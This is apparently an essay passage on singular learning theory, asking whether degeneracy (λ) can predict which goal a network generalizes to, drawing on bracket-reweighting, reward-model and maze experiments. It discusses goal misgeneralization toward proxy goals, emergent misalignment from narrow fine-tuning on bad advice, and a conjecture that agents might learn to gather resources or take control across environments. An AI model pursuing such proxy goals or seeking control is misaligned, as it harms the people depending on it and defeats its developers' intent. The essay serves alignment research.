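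| Training set | Estimated λ of Equal-Count networks | Estimated λ of Nested networks | Mean score of 100 new networks on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 31.0 |
| Almost Nested | hardly changed | rose substantially | 0.4 |
| Almost Equal | fell | fell much more | 49.7 |

The Almost Nested set worked as planned. The estimated λ rose for Nested networks but not for Equal-Count networks, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count.

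The Almost Equal set moved the networks toward Nested, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet expected the additional strings to raise the estimated λ of Equal-Count networks. Instead, it fell for all networks, and most for the Nested ones, so the gap still changed in Nested's favor. They suggest that their change to the data was too large for a formula that describes infinitesimal changes. The effect on behavior may have been smaller because almost equal strings were already fairly common. They make up about 3,700 of every 100,000 random strings, compared with about 500 for almost nested strings.

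I think the mismatch may also arise because the susceptibility describes how the original training loss changes when the posterior shifts, while the new estimates of λ use the loss on the new data. These can move in opposite directions. For example, if new strings raise the loss curvature for a single weight from 1 to 10, the estimated λ rises from 0.08 to 0.33 under Wang and Murfet's settings (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), because the new loss is steeper. But the average of the original loss falls, because the steeper loss keeps the weight closer to its trained value. A positive susceptibility therefore does not guarantee that λ will rise on the new data.

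The example also shows that the estimate can change while λ stays at 1/2. For exact solutions in general, λ stays the same if reweighting changes each input's probability by at most a factor of M, up or down, because the earlier volume argument for covariate shift then applies in both directions. Such reweighting changes only the constant factor in the low-loss volume and the corresponding bounded term of the free energy.

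That term can still matter a lot. Wang and Murfet's change made almost nested strings about 70 times more common. A weight that only those strings constrain would add ½·log 70, or about 2.1 nats, to the free energy of the Nested solution. Ten such weights would lower that solution's odds by a factor of about a billion.

Whatever the mechanism, the retraining results show that training data alone can separate two algorithms that respond differently to reweighting. Wang and Murfet changed which rule the networks learned without showing them any string on which the rules disagree. The new sets also contained fewer distinct strings, so a comparison set with randomly chosen strings repeated equally often would have made the case stronger.

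Wang and Murfet knew which networks were close to Nested because they had tested them on the excluded strings, so the experiment does not show that susceptibilities can reveal which rule an unfamiliar network follows. Someone who had only the training strings would have to find the groups of networks and then work out what each group does on other strings.

Comparing networks from separate training runs can also be misleading. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) gives an example using other measurements. Truong trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, briefly tripled the weight decay at many points in training, and recorded how the test loss responded. Repeated trials from the same point gave very similar responses. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and optimizer helped predict how a network's response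 varied within the same run. But when Truong used them to find a network in another run that would respond similarly, they did 16 percent better than weight norm and loss alone, and 30 percent of placebo versions did at least as well.

None of the fifteen measurements was a susceptibility, but Truong notes that the susceptibility framework does not address whether a measured response is reproducible. The bracket experiment partly answers this question, because strings chosen using six networks changed the behavior of 100 new networks.

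### A probe that the training loss does not feel

Model A shows what susceptibilities cannot do. Baker and colleagues assume that every input has positive probability, which rules out off-support inputs, but their formula still works for this model. Take the training loss as the observable, so that φ = ½(a − a₀)². As a probe, use the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 with some correct output y, where the model's excess loss is ½(b − y)². Then

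χ = −Cov[½(a − a₀)², ½(b − y)²] + Var[½(a − a₀)²].

The training data constrain a and leave b at its prior, so the two weights are independent under the posterior and the covariance is zero. The variance is 1/(2(nβ)²), since a has variance 1/(nβ). So the susceptibility is the same whether the network answers 0, 3 or 1,000 on the new input.

The remaining effect comes from mixing in the probe, which replaces some of the data that would otherwise have constrained a. If the probe makes up 1 percent of the data, nβ times the average training loss rises from 0.5 to 0.505 for every value of b and y.

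We could instead use the loss on the probe input as the observable and ask which training examples affect it. In Model A, none do, because every training example's loss depends only on a, so reweighting the training data cannot change b. Wang and Murfet point out that such targets exist in general and that their method cannot reach them.

If we use the probe input for both the observable and the data shift, the susceptibility does depend on b. With y = 0 and γ = 300, it is about −0.03 for a network with b = 3 and practically zero for one with b = 0. But this requires us to have the probe input, and then we could find b by running the network on it.

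Models B and C show that the problem is not limited to weights that training ignores. The two models have the same loss on every training input, so all susceptibilities computed from those inputs are equal, however we reweight the inputs. Yet the favored solutions behave differently on the new input.

Reweighting can work when the new behavior shares weights with the training behavior. In Model E, f = a·c·x₁ + c·x₂, so the answer at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 is c, which also helps determine the training answers. If we give more weight to training examples with x₁ = 1 whose observed output was too high, the posterior shifts toward larger values of a·c, and c rises too. The new answer therefore has a nonzero susceptibility to these examples, which we can use to choose examples that move the answer. The bracket networks are probably more like Model E than Model A, because a network has to use much of its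 bracket-counting or depth-tracking machinery on the training strings.

### Choosing what to measure

When the shared weights do not answer the question, someone has to choose which input or behavior to test. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), a larger application of the method, illustrates how much depends on this choice. It studies a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. The model had 9 billion weights and had learned from 74,508 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. Like many reward models, it favored long and heavily formatted answers.

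Their observables were the model's losses on a benchmark called RM-Bench. In its Hard comparisons, the worse answer is longer or more formatted, and in its Easy comparisons, the better answer is. The team computed how each training pair affected these losses, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on Hard comparisons and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on Easy ones, while the overall score stayed about the same. The new pair weights also helped when the team used them to train models from the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but helped much less for a model from another family.

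The reward model's training data partly constrained the choice between style and substance. In public datasets of this kind, the longer answer is preferred in only 56 to 63 percent of pairs, so many pairs count against a simple preference for length. The team also applied the method far outside the range where its formula is exact. About 5 percent of the pairs received negative weights, which the team handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the theory indicates which direction to change the data, and that its usefulness for such large changes is an empirical finding.

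The reweighting unexpectedly lowered accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer. On RM-Bench's Easy comparisons for these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs, largely because the preferred answers were so much longer. Restoring their normal weight cut the fall from 44 points to 13.

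Wang and colleagues then used 15 observables, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, instead of three. The fall on these questions shrank to less than 2 points. The gain on Hard comparisons was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on a separate benchmark dropped by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The team could find and reduce the side effect because RM-Bench already included questions that sound dangerous but are not.

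## What further assumptions would let degeneracy predict which goal generalizes?

The learning coefficient λ can predict which goal generalizes only if training ends at the solution that λ favors and we know how that solution behaves off-distribution. Neither condition follows from the training loss. Six assumptions could make this prediction possible, but each one fails in at least one of the models or experiments described so far.

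### Coverage of the situations that matter

Coverage means that every situation that matters in use also occurs in training with a correct answer, and that none is more than M times as common in use as in training. If the network can represent the correct answers, the density-ratio bound then limits the error in use to M times the error in training. Two goals that lead to different behavior in use also have different training losses, so with enough data the posterior concentrates on the right one. The training loss therefore determines which goal is learned, and λ affects only how many examples that takes.

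Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training in which few levels separate the true goal from a proxy goal. Pursuing the proxy earns nearly the same reward as pursuing the true goal in training, but not in deployment. A level is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can fall well short on the true goal. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible reward at which training stops, some policy that counts as near-optimal in training pursues the proxy in deployment. For example, suppose training stops within 1 percent of the best possible reward, 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than half the maximum reward on such a level. If all deployment levels are distinguishing,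 a policy that counts as near-optimal in training can lose more than half the maximum reward in deployment. The theorem does not show that training is likely to find such a policy.

In their experiments, ordinary training often produced agents that pursued the proxy. The agents learned three maze games in which between 0.001 and 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In two of the games, agents pursued the proxy until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10 percent. In the third, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

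### How many examples does a small difference in loss need?

With thin coverage, λ can outweigh the loss for a long time. For the simple, misaligned solution and the complex, aligned one that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare, let Δλ be the gap in λ and ΔL the gap in loss. If the smaller terms of the two free energies cancel, the log-odds for the simple solution are

Δλ·log n − ΔL·n,

which is positive as long as n/log n is below Δλ/ΔL.

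Suppose that one training example in 10,000 distinguishes a shortcut from the intended behavior, and that the shortcut has 2 nats more loss on each of these examples. The average loss gap ΔL is then 0.0002. Suppose also that the shortcut's λ is 50 lower than that of the intended behavior.

| Training examples | Distinguishing examples among them | Log-odds for the shortcut (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | +556 |
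| 1,000,000 | 100 | +491 |
| 3,790,000 | 379 | about 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | −1,194 |

The posterior favors the shortcut up to about 3.8 million examples, then switches quickly to the intended behavior, with odds of about e⁴⁰ to one by 4 million. The switch takes about 25·log n distinguishing examples, which is 345 if it happens at a million total examples and 518 at a billion. As with poisoned documents, the number of distinguishing examples matters much more than their share of the training data.

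Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect a detailed specification of human values to allow many such shortcuts, which are heuristics that comply on most training inputs without capturing the objective. Compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot may make this problem worse, because compression gives up some performance for lower complexity.

Elliott and colleagues apply the same inequality to a fixed amount of training. A policy with regret δ above the optimum can be favored over an optimal policy if its λ is lower by more than δ·n/log n. At a billion episodes, n/log n is about 48 million, so a policy with a δ of one millionth can still be favored if its λ is lower by 49.

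The formula also requires both solutions to be local minima of the average loss or regret. If the shortcut is not a global minimum, Elliott and colleagues must also bound how much the estimated regret can fluctuate near the shortcut relative to its average increase. This bound follows from their other assumptions at a global minimum, but it has to be checked separately at such a shortcut.

### Constant terms that are small beside the gap in λ

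Ranking by λ leaves out the bounded terms of the free energy. This is justified only if those terms are small compared with Δλ·log n, though people often just note that they are small compared with λ log n.

At a million examples, for instance, λ log n is about 4,500 nats when λ is 329. For a competing solution with λ of 328, this term is only 13.8 nats smaller, and the earlier 20-bit behavior would cancel that advantage. In general, a gap of Δλ outweighs a constant difference of k bits only when n exceeds 2^(k/Δλ). For k = 1,000 and Δλ = 1, n would have to exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more examples than any dataset could contain.

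Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior near two solutions can delay the switch between them or remove it. Their estimates for the cheese stage also varied too much for a single estimate to reliably detect a gap of 50, with a standard deviation of 85 across checkpoints and networks.

If the constants are small, λ correctly ranks solutions of equal loss, and the ranking becomes more decisive with more data. Even then, λ would rank implementations of behavior without showing what the behavior is.

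### Training that selects as the posterior does

The odds n^Δλ describe the posterior. They also describe which network training will produce only if training reaches each solution with about the probability the posterior assigns it. The evidence for this is fairly good for solutions that differ on data like the training data, but weak for solutions that behave identically on it.

Researchers who use the assumption also disagree about what n means during training. Elliott and colleagues match n to the total number of episodes the network has seen, so longer training acts like more data. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, n is the fixed size of the dataset, so longer training does not change which solutions are most probable under the posterior.

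Results from the maze games are mixed. Elliott and colleagues found that the estimated λ gradually fell during the cheese stage while the policy hardly changed, as expected if training drifts toward simpler implementations. The order of the stages also matched the theory, and the stage before the corner stage had an average estimated λ of only 28. But the team predicted when networks would start heading for the corner without using λ. A linear formula with two training settings, the share of random levels and how far ahead rewards count, fitted the timing to within about 9 percent. With some settings, the networks skipped the corner stage entirely.

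Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents for much longer in one game. If longer training worked like more data, the agents should eventually pursue the true goal at any positive share of distinguishing levels. The longer runs made the agents only slightly more robust. But those runs may still have been far too short for the agents to switch to the true goal, so this is weak evidence against the assumption that longer training works like more data.

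### Shared machinery that the training data pin down

The fourth assumption is that the weights that produce behavior in training also produce behavior elsewhere. To support a prediction, it has to say more than that. Near each solution w*, changing the weights must not change the outputs in use by much unless it also raises the training loss. Let D(w) be the average divergence, on inputs in use, between the network with weights w and the one with weights w*. The assumption is that

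D(w) ≤ c·K(w)

for some constant c and all w near w*.

This can hold where coverage fails completely. Take a model with one weight, f = a·x, trained only on x = 1 and used only on x = 3. M is infinite, but K = ½(a − a₀)² and the loss in use is 4.5·(a − a₀)², so c is 9. The expected error in use is then about 4.5/n. The training data contain no examples at x = 3, but once they fix a, the architecture allows only one behavior there.

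If the bound holds near every solution, all networks in a basin behave the same way off-distribution, so the posterior odds between basins are also the odds between behaviors. Someone could then test one network from each known basin on new inputs and use λ to forecast which of those basins training will reach, though the forecast would not cover unknown basins.

In Model A, the weight b can change D without changing K, so no finite c exists. Sharing weights is not sufficient either, because in Model E the new answer is c, but the data fix only the product a·c. In the bracket reweighting experiment, changing the mix of training strings changed the answers on excluded strings. This supports the weaker claim that the two kinds of behavior share weights, but it does not show that the training strings determine those answers.

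### A known prior on the free directions

When the training data leave some directions free, the prior determines the probability of each behavior along them. We can calculate these probabilities if we know the prior and if training amounts to sampling from the posterior. In Model A, a standard normal prior on b gives a 95 percent chance that the new answer is between −1.96 and 1.96. If the low-loss strip varies in width, as in Model B, we have to weight the prior by the width.

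This assumption accounts for most of the prediction, and λ contributes little. It is also hard to satisfy for a large network, because the prior is defined over weights, while the question is about behavior. In fine-tuning, the relevant prior is roughly the neighborhood of the pretrained weights. Researchers can test the pretrained model, but they do not know which behaviors are easy to reach from it.

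Model F shows how such a prior can decide between a narrow lesson and a general one. Suppose a model receives bad financial advice as training data, and let

f = g + s·h·z,

where an output of 1 means bad advice and 0 means ordinary advice. The input z is 1 for questions about finance and 0 for everything else. The constant s is the strength with which the pretrained network distinguishes finance from other subjects. Fine-tuning starts from g = h = 0 and uses only financial questions, so

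K = ½(g + s·h − 1)².

The general solution, g = 1 and h = 0, gives bad advice on every subject. With s = 0.2, the narrow solution is g = 0 and h = 5, which gives bad advice only on finance. Both solutions have the same training loss, the same λ of 1/2 and the same width of low-loss strip. But the general solution is closer to the pretrained weights, at distance 1 rather than 5. Under a normal prior with variance 1 centered on the pretrained weights, the density is about 160,000 times higher at the general solution than at the narrow one. Gradient descent ends at g = 0.96, so the model's advice is almost as bad on other subjects as on finance.

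With s = 3, gradient descent ends at g = 0.1, and the misbehavior stays mostly within finance. The fine-tuning data are the same in both cases, but the pretrained network differs.

### A test: narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it misbehave more broadly, is the closest existing test of the assumptions of shared machinery and a known prior. A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could learn to behave badly only about finance or in general, and the training data do not distinguish the two.

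*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues as showing, with measures of efficiency and stability, that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. The direction of this result fits Model F, where a solution that needs less change to the weights has a higher prior density. But it is limited evidence that these measures can predict generalization. Researchers must test both solutions outside the training domain to call one general and the other narrow, so on this description the measures compare solutions whose spread was already known. A prediction would start from the pretrained model and a new dataset and forecast how far the misbehavior will spread.

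Zhang and colleagues tested several related ideas. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters for two of Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen models and used Microsoft's Phi-4 in some experiments. The training sets included insecure code, several kinds of harmful advice, and real answers to chemistry questions. Language models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to three sets of questions, with 24, 320 and 1,414 items.

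In most cases, the lower the loss on the narrow training data, the more misaligned the model was elsewhere. This supports the idea that behavior inside and outside the training domain relies on shared machinery. In Model F, g likewise rises from 0 to 0.96 as the training loss falls.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. They checked whether any run had both a lower training loss and better alignment than another. The largest such difference in alignment was small, and it shrank as they scored more answers, so much of it was probably sampling noise. They caution that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that cause the same problem. Changing the schedule is a weak way to search for other solutions, and they did not measure λ or basin volume.

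The outcome was partly predictable from the pretrained model. On the two larger question sets, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the pretrained model's scores on the same questions. Internal activations on the question alone, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later scores. But the team fitted this predictor to scores from the fine-tuned model and tested it on other questions for the same model. Filling in missing scores this way, after some misbehavior has been observed, is easier than forecasting the misbehavior in advance. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the starting model can't determine everything, because fine-tuning it on different datasets did not give nearly identical scores on every question.

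Other results support a common general solution. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changed the weights in similar directions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that all its sets of incorrect advice made GPT-4o misaligned to a similar degree, though subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. These similarities were also observed after fine-tuning, so they describe the spread of misalignment but did not predict it.

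The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. Differences in response length explained most of the apparent reversal, and once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

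Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set should separate the two solutions. In Model F, good answers on other subjects force g = 0 and leave only the narrow solution. For real models, researchers disagree about whether mixing in ordinary data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change substantially when the test prompts are longer. Testing a theory that predicts the spread of misalignment would require a more stable measurement of it.

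### An architecture whose easy functions are the projectible ones

The remaining assumption is that the functions with low λ or a large share of weight space in a given architecture are the ones people would consider projectible. If so, networks would tend to continue patterns as people do, and a low λ would be a reason to expect a natural generalization. The evidence that networks generalize well on ordinary data gives this some support, but nobody has shown that it holds in general for a particular architecture. *From SLT to AIT* leaves open which architectures have a prior like one over short programs. The essay also assumes that some efficient program predicts the data well. Bushnaq observes that this is true of many real problems but does not know why.

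Emergent misalignment suggests that a natural generalization may still be the wrong one. "Give bad advice" is arguably more projectible than the grue-like rule "give bad advice about finance and good advice about everything else". A network that prefers the first rule generalizes in a way that people can easily describe, but it becomes harmful on every subject.

The same applies to goals that would be useful in almost any environment. Elliott and colleagues suggest that it might be simpler for an agent trained in many environments to gather resources or take control in all of them than to learn a separate strategy for each. The posterior could then put more weight on this policy even if it earned slightly less reward. Their experiments did not test this, and it follows from the trade-off only if the general strategy has the lower λ, which nobody has measured.

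### Is degeneracy still informative?

Several of the researchers who make the strongest case for λ work at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety. The theory of Elliott and colleagues allows that a policy from early in training may be simpler than the final one and use a different algorithm, because that is the best choice for the amount of data so far. They describe a more common view, in which the early policy is a rough version of the final one and falls short because of imperfect optimization or too little computing power. Developers who hold the common view might stop training once the reward looks good and never learn that the network follows a different goal.

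Critics can answer that this explains how a wrong goal could persist but not which one. Models B and C have the same λ at every solution but behave in opposite ways on the new input. The defenders' best reply is that they combine λ with measurements of individual components and with changes to the data, as in the bracket experiment. Elliott and colleagues also propose a direct test, which they have not run. They would extend their grid to mazes and check whether λ, estimated on one class of levels, detects changes in performance on levels the network never saw in training.

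Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also respond to the view that testing and practical training methods will be enough without theory. They compare AI to steam engines, which engineers first improved by tinkering. As engines ran at higher pressures, accidents multiplied, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is a reason to want a theory of generalization, but it isn't evidence that this theory is the right one. They concede that we may not be able to gain the understanding that safety requires.

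One reason to consider other tools is that singular learning theory, as Skalse notes in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, models networks as Bayesian learners and assumes that training and test data come independently from one distribution, though there are ways to relax this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid both assumptions by changing the training objective. An adversary searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. They prove, without using λ or a prior, that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the best achievable is also within ε of optimal for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

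The method helped but did not solve the problem. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods led agents to the true goal when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. The strongest version, which used the exact best score for each level, worked in every game at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. A version that estimated the best score from experience did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. With no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

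Supporters of the theory can reply that this amounts to a better way of achieving coverage. The adversary needs a simulator that can produce the situations that matter and a reward that is correct in them. Developers have neither for a condition they have not thought of, so the agent's behavior there again depends on its prior and on what its weights share with training. Theory could still help the adversary, because if developers could estimate the gap in λ between a proxy and the true goal, they could use the finite-data formula to calculate roughly how many distinguishing levels the agent needs to see.
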